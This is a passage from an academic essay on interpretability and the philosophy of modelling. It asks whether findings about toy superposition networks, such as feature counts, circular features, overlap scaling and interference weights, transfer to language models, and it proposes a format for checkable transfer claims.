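Researchers choose how many units an autoencoder has, so having more units than neurons doesn't show that there are more features than neurons. They still have to show that different units correspond to different features, and Bricken and colleagues found a reason to doubt this. An autoencoder with 512 units had one unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One with 4,096 units had three, and a larger one had more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this *feature splitting* and suggest that the correct number of units matters less than one might think, but it matters a great deal for the claim that there are more features than dimensions.

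Splitting can be extreme. Shi and colleagues cite a case from Dan Braun and co-authors in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 units for a cluster around a single direction, while another, trained partly to preserve the language model's output, used two. Removing that direction after the first token barely changed the output, so most of the 593 units described something the language model barely used.

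The usual tests may also be too easy to pass. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and co-authors (2026) studied autoencoders whose directions hardly moved from their random starting points. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) finds in theory that units can mix features because those features often occur together. This can happen even when the features aren't correlated, since two independent features that are each active 90% of the time occur together 81% of the time. The independent, sparse features of the toy networks seldom occur together, so an autoencoder that recovers them may still mix a language model's features.

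Researchers have since trained much larger autoencoders, including one for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which about 12 million were ever active. "Gemma Scope", which presents a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models, warns that an autoencoder with 30 million units would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

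In a 2023 study that Shi and colleagues also discuss, Wes Gurnee and co-authors tested, without autoencoders, how well small groups of neurons in the Pythia language models could detect a given property of the text. In early layers, single neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three neurons separated one compound from other word combinations almost perfectly. Gurnee and co-authors took this as evidence of superposition, but they didn't try to show that features outnumber neurons.

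The 512-neuron language model still seems likely to represent more features than it has neurons. For that to be false, the 3,636 units would have to include an average of at least seven units per feature, whereas base64 split into only three. But the autoencoder results don't rule out duplication on that scale, and for large language models the number of units doesn't reliably indicate the number of features.

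### Overlap and the effect of width

Another test used features chosen in advance, so there was no need to search for them. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) wanted to explain why a language model's loss falls so regularly as the model grows. They trained ReLU output networks on up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others, and varied the number of dimensions m. They kept superposition weak by shrinking the weights during training, or made it strong by pushing the length of every feature's direction towards 1.

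Under weak superposition, a toy network encodes only the most common features, so its loss depends on how common the dropped features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, then in the ideal case the loss is proportional to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%.

Strong superposition makes the loss depend mainly on the squared overlaps between directions, (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². For n directions of length 1, the largest overlap can't be smaller than κ, where

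κ² = (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, κ² is close to 1/m. With 1,000 features, for example, κ² is 0.019 in 50 dimensions and 0.009 in 100. Doubling the width should therefore roughly halve the loss, and it did for many distributions of feature frequencies. When a few features were far more common than the rest, the loss fell faster.

To compare this with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. They examined the output head, the table of weights that turns a language model's last activations into a score for each token. The head has one direction per token, so they could measure the overlaps directly. They did this for four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m. They then fitted the losses with

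L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on size. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04, and published results for the Chinchilla language models implied 0.88 ± 0.06. The toy networks predict 1.

This is the closest numerical agreement between a toy network and language models so far, but much of it follows from treating tokens as features. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the head has at most a few thousand dimensions, so there must be more directions than dimensions unless most token vectors have almost no length. Random directions would also overlap by about 1/m. The exponent is harder to explain in these ways, although it is below 1 by about twice the stated margin.

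Wider language models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues expect part of the loss to come from the layers that process the text. They suggest that this part falls at a similar rate to the part due to width, but the fit can't separate the two. They also leave open why language models are in strong superposition without anything that pushes the directions towards length 1. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis includes no measurements from the intermediate layers, where interpretability researchers most want to know about superposition.

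### Adversarial attacks

Interference should also make networks easier to fool, and Elhage and colleagues thought this result might generalize. The evidence so far comes mainly from vision networks. Shi and colleagues review work by Edward Stevinson and co-authors, who trained small networks with a narrow layer on artificial data. The most effective attacks followed the overlaps between directions almost exactly. When the layer was wide enough for all the directions to be at right angles to each other, all 1,000 attempts failed. In vision transformers trained on small photographs, attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely as the layer became narrower.

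Other studies conflict on whether training a network to resist attacks reduces superposition. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis found signs of less superposition in the more robust versions of an image classifier. Leonard Bereska and co-authors estimated the number of features in another way and found that it could rise as robustness improved. Neither group could count the features directly, so the conflict may come from how they measured.

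### Features that need more than one direction

Toy networks can't show that every feature has a single direction, because their designers assume it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for exceptions in language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

Activations can fill a plane even when the features behind them are ordinary. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they could be two ordinary features. Breeds of dog could be several features that never occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it in either of these ways. They grouped autoencoder units with similar directions and tested each group for irreducibility. Of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In all three, the activations lay in order around a circle. Mistral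 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months.

The team then asked whether language models use the circles. They gave them questions such as what day is two days from Monday, 49 for days and 144 for months:

| Language model | Days correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

In Llama and Mistral, Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one day's place on the circle to another's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the layer's activations with those from a question about the other day. Points between the days are also meaningful, with "very early on Monday" lying closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" does.

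This is evidence against an assumption of the toy networks, but it is compatible with superposition. Engels and colleagues propose replacing each feature's direction Wᵢ with a small subspace. A layer would still have far more features than dimensions, with their subspaces almost at right angles to each other. They found only a few interpretable features that need more than one dimension, and they can't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

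### Correlated features and regular shapes

A circle could also come from ordinary features with one direction each. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the ReLU output network on data from real text. Each input lists which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network has to reproduce the list. The features are the words, so the researchers still know exactly what the features are, but the correlations between them now come from natural language.

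Correlations between features can make interference useful. Suppose two features always occur together with the same strength x, and both are represented in a single dimension with weight 1/√2. Each readout is then ½x + ½x = x, which is exactly right, and half of it comes from interference. McGrath found the same shared-direction solution for independent features, but there it returns only their average. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can also help when there are many features. If the data vary along only m independent directions, a network with m dimensions can rebuild them without error, and its interference always adds to the signal.

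In the text data, the months form a circle because each month appears most often with its neighbours in the calendar. A linear readout recovers 98% of the variance of the month words, so the network doesn't need the ReLU to remove interference for them. "Christmas" lies near "December", and "December" helps the network return "Christmas" when both appear in a passage. This effect is even clearer for the surnames of the Beatles, because the network barely recovers one of them alone but does much better when related words are present.

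Related words also formed clusters. These were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but they reappeared when training penalized large weights. In the usual toy solution, each encoded feature has a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of encoded features. If the network uses correlations between features instead, the squared lengths can add up to only m, the number of dimensions. A penalty on weights therefore favours clusters, and language model training usually includes one. Bricken and colleagues had already found that similar units in their one-layer language model point in similar directions. They concluded that its superposition was denser and more structured than in the toy networks.

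In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations form a ring, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in antipodal pairs when it had six to ten. So the shapes from the 2022 toy model can still appear, depending on the number of dimensions as well as on the correlations.

The circles in language models may be several one-dimensional features whose correlations form a ring, or a single quantity that the model computes with. Prieto and colleagues also give examples of the second kind, such as a network that learned the relative positions of American cities and encoded a map of the country, although nothing in its data made one city occur with another. They suggest checking whether a shape matches the way features occur together.

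That check won't settle the matter for days and months, because they occur together in text and are also used in calendar arithmetic. GPT-2's scores are suggestive, though, because they are close to what guessing would get, about 7 days and 12 months right. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, which correlations in text would explain well. Mistral and Llama may have learned similar circles from their text and then learned to calculate with them.

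Engels and colleagues describe the days of the week in their plots as lying at the corners of a heptagon, which resembles the toy polygons but doesn't match the reported results. Seven equal arrows evenly spaced in a plane would each have a dimensionality of 2/7, since the squared projections add up to 7/2, and Elhage and colleagues did not report that fraction. The order of the corners also matters in the heptagon, where Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, whereas the features in a toy pentagon are interchangeable. Prieto and colleagues contrast such ordered circles, and the clusters of related features, with the regular shapes of the toy networks. There is little evidence so far that those regular shapes occur in language models.

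### A toy network built for a stated problem

Olah and colleagues began their 2025 note on interference weights with a puzzle about a language model. Bricken and colleagues had calculated how strongly each autoencoder unit raises or lowers the score of each possible next token, and had compared the Arabic-script unit with its counterpart in their second language model. The two units were active on nearly the same text, with a correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their effects on tokens was only 0.23. Their effects were similar for Arabic-script tokens but differed for almost all others.

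Olah and colleagues suspected that most of the disagreement was noise from superposition. If features overlap, the calculated effect of one feature on another is non-zero for many pairs that have no useful connection. They call these values *interference weights*. The ReLU output network is a simple case because its only task is to reproduce each feature. The diagonal entries of WᵀW do this, and the other entries are mostly interference.

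In two toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, trained from different random starts, the useful weights agreed and the interference weights didn't, much as in the language models. This resemblance required stopping the training early. With full training, the interference weights became more structured and less like those in the language models, and in one setting they showed the angles of a pentagon.

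The base64 unit was harder to reproduce because its useful weights and interference weights overlap in size. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy network, which has to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for a table of numbers A that they chose. They wanted the two kinds of weight to overlap, and they wanted a pair of networks to agree neither too much nor too little, even after full training. They found a setting that met every requirement except the last. Because they adjusted the setup so much, the resemblance shows that interference could produce the pattern in the language models but adds little evidence that interference does produce it.

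The toy network is also useful for testing methods. Researchers can find which of its weights are useful by deleting them one at a time and checking whether the loss gets worse. A language model with ten million features has 100 trillion pairs of features, too many to test this way. Olah and colleagues used the toy network to compare methods that need less computation, such as keeping only the weights with large average effects. They describe all of this as very preliminary, and a method that works in the toy network could still fail in a language model. They propose checking these methods against the deletion test on a small sample of a language model's weights.

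## Why an unstated target makes transfer claims hard to judge

Engels and colleagues found circular features in language models, which the toy networks don't have. Liu and colleagues found overlaps between directions that shrink with width much as the toy networks predict. It is tempting to count the first result against the toy networks and the second in their favour, but that depends on what the transfer claim was about. The argument runs as follows:

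1. A transfer claim says that a target has some property because a toy network has a related one.
2. Whether the claim is true depends on the target, on the key that turns the toy network's property into the target's, and on how close the fit has to be.
3. Published transfer claims often leave at least one of these open.
4. The same finding can then confirm the claim, refute it or be beside the point, depending on how a reader fills the gap.
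5. So researchers can't judge such a claim by the evidence until somebody fills the gap.

The word "because" in premise 1 means that the toy result is a reason to expect the property in the target, since no toy network has any influence on GPT-2. That reason usually assumes that the same cause operates in both. A transfer claim can therefore fail even when the target has the property, if a different cause produced it. For example, a layer might have polysemantic neurons only because two features happened to settle on the same neuron early in training.

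Weisberg supports premise 2 in *Validating Idealized Models*. He argues that scientists who validate a model are confirming a hypothesis about how the model relates to the world, and that the hypothesis depends on their goals. His example is the beech forest that once covered much of central Europe, with patches of other species and ages. In a simple model by the ecologist Wissel, each cell of a grid passes through four stages, from open ground to mature beech. When an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north loses its shade and may die too, which is enough to produce patches from a random start. A later model called BEFORE adds four height layers and storms that topple the tallest trees. Weisberg says it would be wrong to accuse the Wissel model of misrepresenting the forest's height, because it isn't meant to represent height. Similarly, a toy network without attention doesn't misrepresent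 attention unless somebody uses it to make a claim about attention.

Premise 3 is the least secure, because "often" is supported by a handful of examples rather than a count. Several come from the 2022 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues write about "real neural networks" without saying which ones, and rank results by how likely they are to generalize without saying how close the match must be. Liu and colleagues were much more specific about which language models they meant and what they measured, but whether their result matches the prediction still depends on the tolerance. Their exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 agrees with the predicted value of 1 if an error of 10% is acceptable, but not if the prediction has to lie within twice the stated margin, between 0.83 and 0.99.

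Philosophers can be unclear about targets too. The Hawk–Dove model uses game theory to explain why animals of the same species often settle conflicts without a dangerous fight. According to Verreault-Julien, the philosopher Collin Rice has written both that the model has no real-world target and that such modelling can give true information about real phenomena. Verreault-Julien considers these statements inconsistent, because anyone who uses the model to reason about real animals has given it a real target.

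### Three findings and three readings

The claim that networks encode features the way the toy networks do could be about GPT-2, neural networks in general or just some possible network. If the key carries over three properties unchanged, then in the target each feature has one direction, there are more features than dimensions, and groups of similar features form polygons. The table shows how three findings bear on each reading of the claim. The third finding is partly hypothetical, since nobody has searched GPT-2 for polygons thoroughly enough to rule them out.

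| Finding | GPT-2 | Networks in general | Some possible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some language models have circular features | Counts against the claim | Counts slightly against it | Beside the point |
| Squared overlaps in output heads shrink roughly as 1/m | Supports one part | Supports one part weakly | Adds nothing new |
| A thorough search of GPT-2 finds no polygons | Refutes one part | Counts slightly against it | Beside the point |

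GPT-2 represents the days of the week as a circle, which is an exception to the rule that each feature has one direction, unless the circle turns out to consist of several ordinary features. A few exceptions in a few language models hardly affect a claim about what networks generally do. They don't affect a claim about what networks can do, because a circle in GPT-2 doesn't rule out another network that gives every feature a single direction.

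The overlaps support the claim that GPT-2 has more features than dimensions, though only in its output head and only if tokens count as features. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, because all four families that Liu and colleagues measured are language models. They also show that such an encoding is possible, which the toy networks had already shown.

If GPT-2 had no polygons, the part of the claim about polygons would be false of GPT-2, but the other two parts could still be true. This would be only one counterexample to a claim about networks in general, and it couldn't refute a claim about a possible network, since trained toy networks with pentagons already exist.

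The key matters as much as the target. The toy model's pentagons persisted only when their features differed slightly in how often they occurred, and a language model's features differ far more. A researcher whose key took this into account would expect GPT-2 to have few pentagons or none. The failed search would then confirm that researcher's claim about GPT-2, although it refuted the claim made with the first key.

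An ambiguous claim can also look better than it is. Elliott-Graves considers the defence that Schelling's model, when applied to Philadelphia, explains only how the city *could* have become segregated. She replies that we can learn this from the model without applying it to Philadelphia. If the model is supposed to explain what actually happened there, she thinks the explanation is probably false. "Superposition explains polysemantic neurons" can likewise mean that superposition could make neurons polysemantic, or that it actually does so in real networks. A reader who doesn't separate these readings may think the toy networks have established the second, more interesting one.

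### Toy networks as guides to research

One objection is that scientific work can proceed without a stated target. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small robots, which he called tortoises, to help explain animal behaviour. They didn't model any particular species, but they have influenced researchers for decades. Researchers who simulate invented animals still disagree about whether such work can be relevant to biology if it doesn't model a real animal.

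The mathematician Vito Volterra, who took up biology because of practical questions about Italian fisheries, also recommended starting with hypotheses that deviate from reality, in a passage that Weisberg quotes. He advises then comparing the results with actual statistics, only qualitatively if necessary, and refining the hypotheses.

Toy networks have been useful because they gave researchers a reason to look for features along directions rather than in single neurons, and Bricken and colleagues did so with some success using autoencoders. But a toy network can suggest a good experiment even if every transfer claim based on it is false. The argument concerns only what someone may conclude about other networks from toy ones, not whether to build or explore toy networks.

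Researchers who publish results on small networks are often asked to prove that their results apply to language models. One defence, from 2026, compares small networks to Mendel's peas and laboratory mice. The cancer researcher Judah Folkman had cured tumours in mice with drugs that stop new blood vessels from growing. When a reporter asked what this meant, he replied that he could probably cure you if you were a mouse with cancer. Drugs of this kind later became a common treatment for people. The defence is that researchers should first learn to explain networks simple enough to understand fully, and then ask which principles also hold in larger ones.

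Folkman's work on cancer in mice suggests, by analogy, that results about small networks can be worth publishing. It also shows the value of stating a target. His claim was about mice, and the claim about people was separate and needed clinical trials. A similarly careful claim about superposition would be that a ReLU output network with five features, two dimensions and 90% sparsity will probably arrange its features in a pentagon. The claim that "neural networks use superposition" is more like announcing a cure for cancer without naming the species, because it doesn't specify which networks it covers.

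### Targets that move

A model's target can also change for good reasons as research proceeds. Weisberg has written about models with a "moving target". As Verreault-Julien describes, scientists may use a model to reason about a supposed part of the world, realize that it doesn't exist, and give the model a different target.

Stuart and Kozlov (2025), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, discuss a longer series of changes that Nancy Nersessian documented in a neuroengineering laboratory. To understand how brains learn, the researchers there separated neurons from rat embryos and let them form new connections on an eight-by-eight grid with 60 electrodes. Bursts of activity kept spreading across the whole dish, and the researchers assumed they were noise that prevented the dish from learning. One researcher then built a computer model of the dish and displayed it as a network. The group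 could now distinguish about ten kinds of burst, and they began to study and use the bursts they had tried to get rid of. Their explanations of what the computer model was a model of ranged from learning to cortical neurons to the model itself.

Stuart and Kozlov call this kind of process *generative abstraction*. In ordinary, subtractive abstraction, a modeller leaves details out and can put them back to get closer to the target. Once the target has changed, putting back details of the old one may make the model worse. A minimal cell is meant to show how few genes a cell can have, so adding features of a human liver cell would defeat its purpose. Stuart and Kozlov see nothing in Frigg and Nguyen's account that rules out such changes, because the key can connect a model to a target other than the one that inspired it.

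The neuroengineers made progress even though they disagreed about what their model was of, so premise 3 can't mean that researchers should choose a target at the start and keep it. But their success is easiest to judge where the target was definite. They successfully used the computer model to program two dishes, one to behave like a moth heading for a light and the other like an arm colouring between lines. Stuart and Kozlov urge scientists to keep track of their targets, because a model needs a new justification for each new target.

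Researchers have also given the toy superposition networks new targets. In 2022 the networks were meant to help explain polysemantic neurons in real networks, and by 2025 Olah and colleagues were using them to study interference between the units of autoencoders. Researchers can do this without defending the original claims. But if a finding in GPT-2 refutes a claim about GPT-2, changing the toy network's target to a merely possible network keeps the toy network useful without making the claim true.

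### Features that nobody can list

The unstated target may not be the real problem, because researchers would struggle to check many transfer claims even if every claim had a clear target. Nobody can list the features of a language model. This kind of difficulty is common, and *Model Evaluation* (Parker 2024) includes limited observations of the target among the obstacles to evaluating models.

Even a complete list of GPT-2's features wouldn't be enough to judge a transfer claim whose target is unstated. A researcher who meant networks in general could treat GPT-2 as an exception, and one who meant a possible network could ignore the list. Some tests don't need a complete list. Liu and colleagues used tokens to avoid searching for features, and researchers can also add invented words to the training text and see how a language model encodes them.

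The two problems are also connected, since a claim about features has to say what counts as a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against assuming that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only correct one. Likewise, the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. If so, there may be no single list of GPT-2's features to discover, and a transfer claim should specify which decomposition it relies on.

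Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" to mean either something inside the network, such as a direction, or a property of the input, such as containing the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. The ambiguity causes no problems in the toy network, where every encoded input has exactly one direction.

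What counts as a feature matters for the days of the week in GPT-2, whose representations lie on a circle in a plane. If each day is a feature, seven features share two dimensions, which looks like superposition. Engels and colleagues instead treat the whole circle as one two-dimensional feature, and one such feature in a plane isn't superposition. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, so researchers could agree on the target and on everything they had observed in it, and still disagree about whether the toy result holds there.

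### Adequacy for a purpose

Another objection is that we should judge toy networks by whether they serve their purpose, not by what they represent. Parker develops such a view in an earlier article, also called *Model Evaluation* (2020). A model is adequate for a purpose in a particular instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if certain kinds of people, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, would very likely achieve the purpose. For example, a storm surge model might be adequate in this second sense if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center can reliably use it to predict whether the sea will rise above dangerous levels, as long as they follow the usual method and the power stays on.

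A more accurate model isn't always more adequate for its purpose. A model's equations may be very accurate but so complicated that its users can't find the explanation in them. A less accurate model may predict well because its errors cancel out. Judged by adequacy, a toy network might be a better tool than a realistic one because researchers can understand it.

The objection is correct for some purposes. The toy networks are adequate for showing that a trained network can encode more features than it has dimensions, which requires no target outside the toy networks themselves. Some philosophers hold more generally that scientists can justify models built for purposes other than explanation without appealing to what the models represent.

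But most purposes that make toy networks important involve other networks. On Parker's view, a model has to suit its target, user, method, circumstances and goal together. Parker leaves out the target only for tools that don't represent anything, such as hammers. If the goal is to explain polysemantic neurons in language models, stating the goal already means stating a target. The goal may also need clarifying, since people disagree about what counts as a successful explanation.

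The target also matters for testing. Olah and colleagues used a toy network to compare methods for finding the useful weights among the interference. Because the goal is to find such weights in language models, this is what *Model Evaluation* calls an indirect test. Parker's example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Rather than wait for an accident, scientists test the model on other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, a good result may provide only weak evidence that the model would work for the reactor. Similarly, nobody can tell how much a method's success in the toy network should count for language models without knowing which differences between the two affect the method.

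Parker also suggests that when scientists can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, they consider another that is easier to assess. The philosopher Joel Katzav has proposed judging climate models by whether they reveal real possibilities, and Parker recasts this as a purpose that is easier to assess than predicting the climate to within a fixed margin. A researcher could likewise use toy networks to suggest what language models might do, rather than to predict what they do. This is sensible if the researcher states the easier purpose, because otherwise readers may take evidence that the networks are adequate for it as evidence that they are adequate for the harder one.

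Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor standard when the people who generate data aren't the people who use them, as in some microbiome research. Her challenge is about models of data, but toy networks have a similar split between builders and users. Elhage and colleagues built theirs to study superposition, and others now cite the results for their own purposes. Showing that a toy network is adequate for its original purpose doesn't show that it is adequate for a later one, so later users have to state both their purpose and their target.

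### What a checkable claim would state

Ecologists often choose their tests in advance. Weisberg describes how Volker Grimm and co-authors select patterns from observations and reject models that fail to reproduce them. One example is about nomadic herdsmen in north Cameroon, who negotiate with farmers for access to pasture. In one theory the herdsmen consider only the cost, and in another they remember who agreed and who refused in the past. Real herdsmen maintain relationships across many villages. Only the second theory reproduces this pattern, so the first can be rejected even though the pattern is qualitative.

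BEFORE's developers also took care that the patterns they were looking for could emerge in the model without being built into its rules. Similarly, a transfer claim should be about something the toy network could have failed to show, such as superposition, rather than something its designers assumed, such as one direction per feature.

To be checkable, the claim should state a target, a property of the toy network, a key, a tolerance and an observation that would defeat it. One claim from the 2022 paper is that neurons become more polysemantic as features become sparser. Elhage and colleagues supported it with observations of existing networks, but they had to guess how sparse the features were. Invented words would let researchers control the sparsity, and the claim could then take this form:

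| Part of the claim | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Target | The 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer language model, trained on ordinary text with 200 invented words added |
| Property of the toy network | With a ReLU in the middle layer, each neuron responds to one feature on dense data and to several on very sparse data |
| Key | Each invented word counts as a feature, and only the direction of change carries over: when the words are rarer, a larger share of the neurons that respond to any of them respond to more than one |
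| Tolerance | Over ten training runs, this share rises by at least 10 percentage points on average when every word becomes 100 times rarer |
| Defeating observation | The share rises by less than that or falls, although the neurons' activations together still distinguish the words |

The numbers are examples, but researchers would have to fix them before the experiment, along with a threshold for when a neuron responds. They would also have to make the words equally useful for prediction, for instance by always following each one with its own token. There are fewer invented words than neurons, so the words don't have to share neurons. Sharing that arises by chance should affect common and rare words about equally, so it shouldn't produce the predicted rise.

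The last row's condition is needed because a language model might ignore very rare words, and the test would then have no result. The condition also rules out a cause of polysemantic neurons that Bricken and colleagues identified, in which training merges several features and the activations no longer differ between them.

This version is much narrower than the original. If it passed the test, it would be true of one small language model and 200 artificial words. A researcher making the same claim about Llama 3 8B would need a new target and perhaps a new tolerance, but could cite the small language model as evidence. If the narrower claim failed the test, the toy result would still be true of the toy networks, and Llama might still behave like them.
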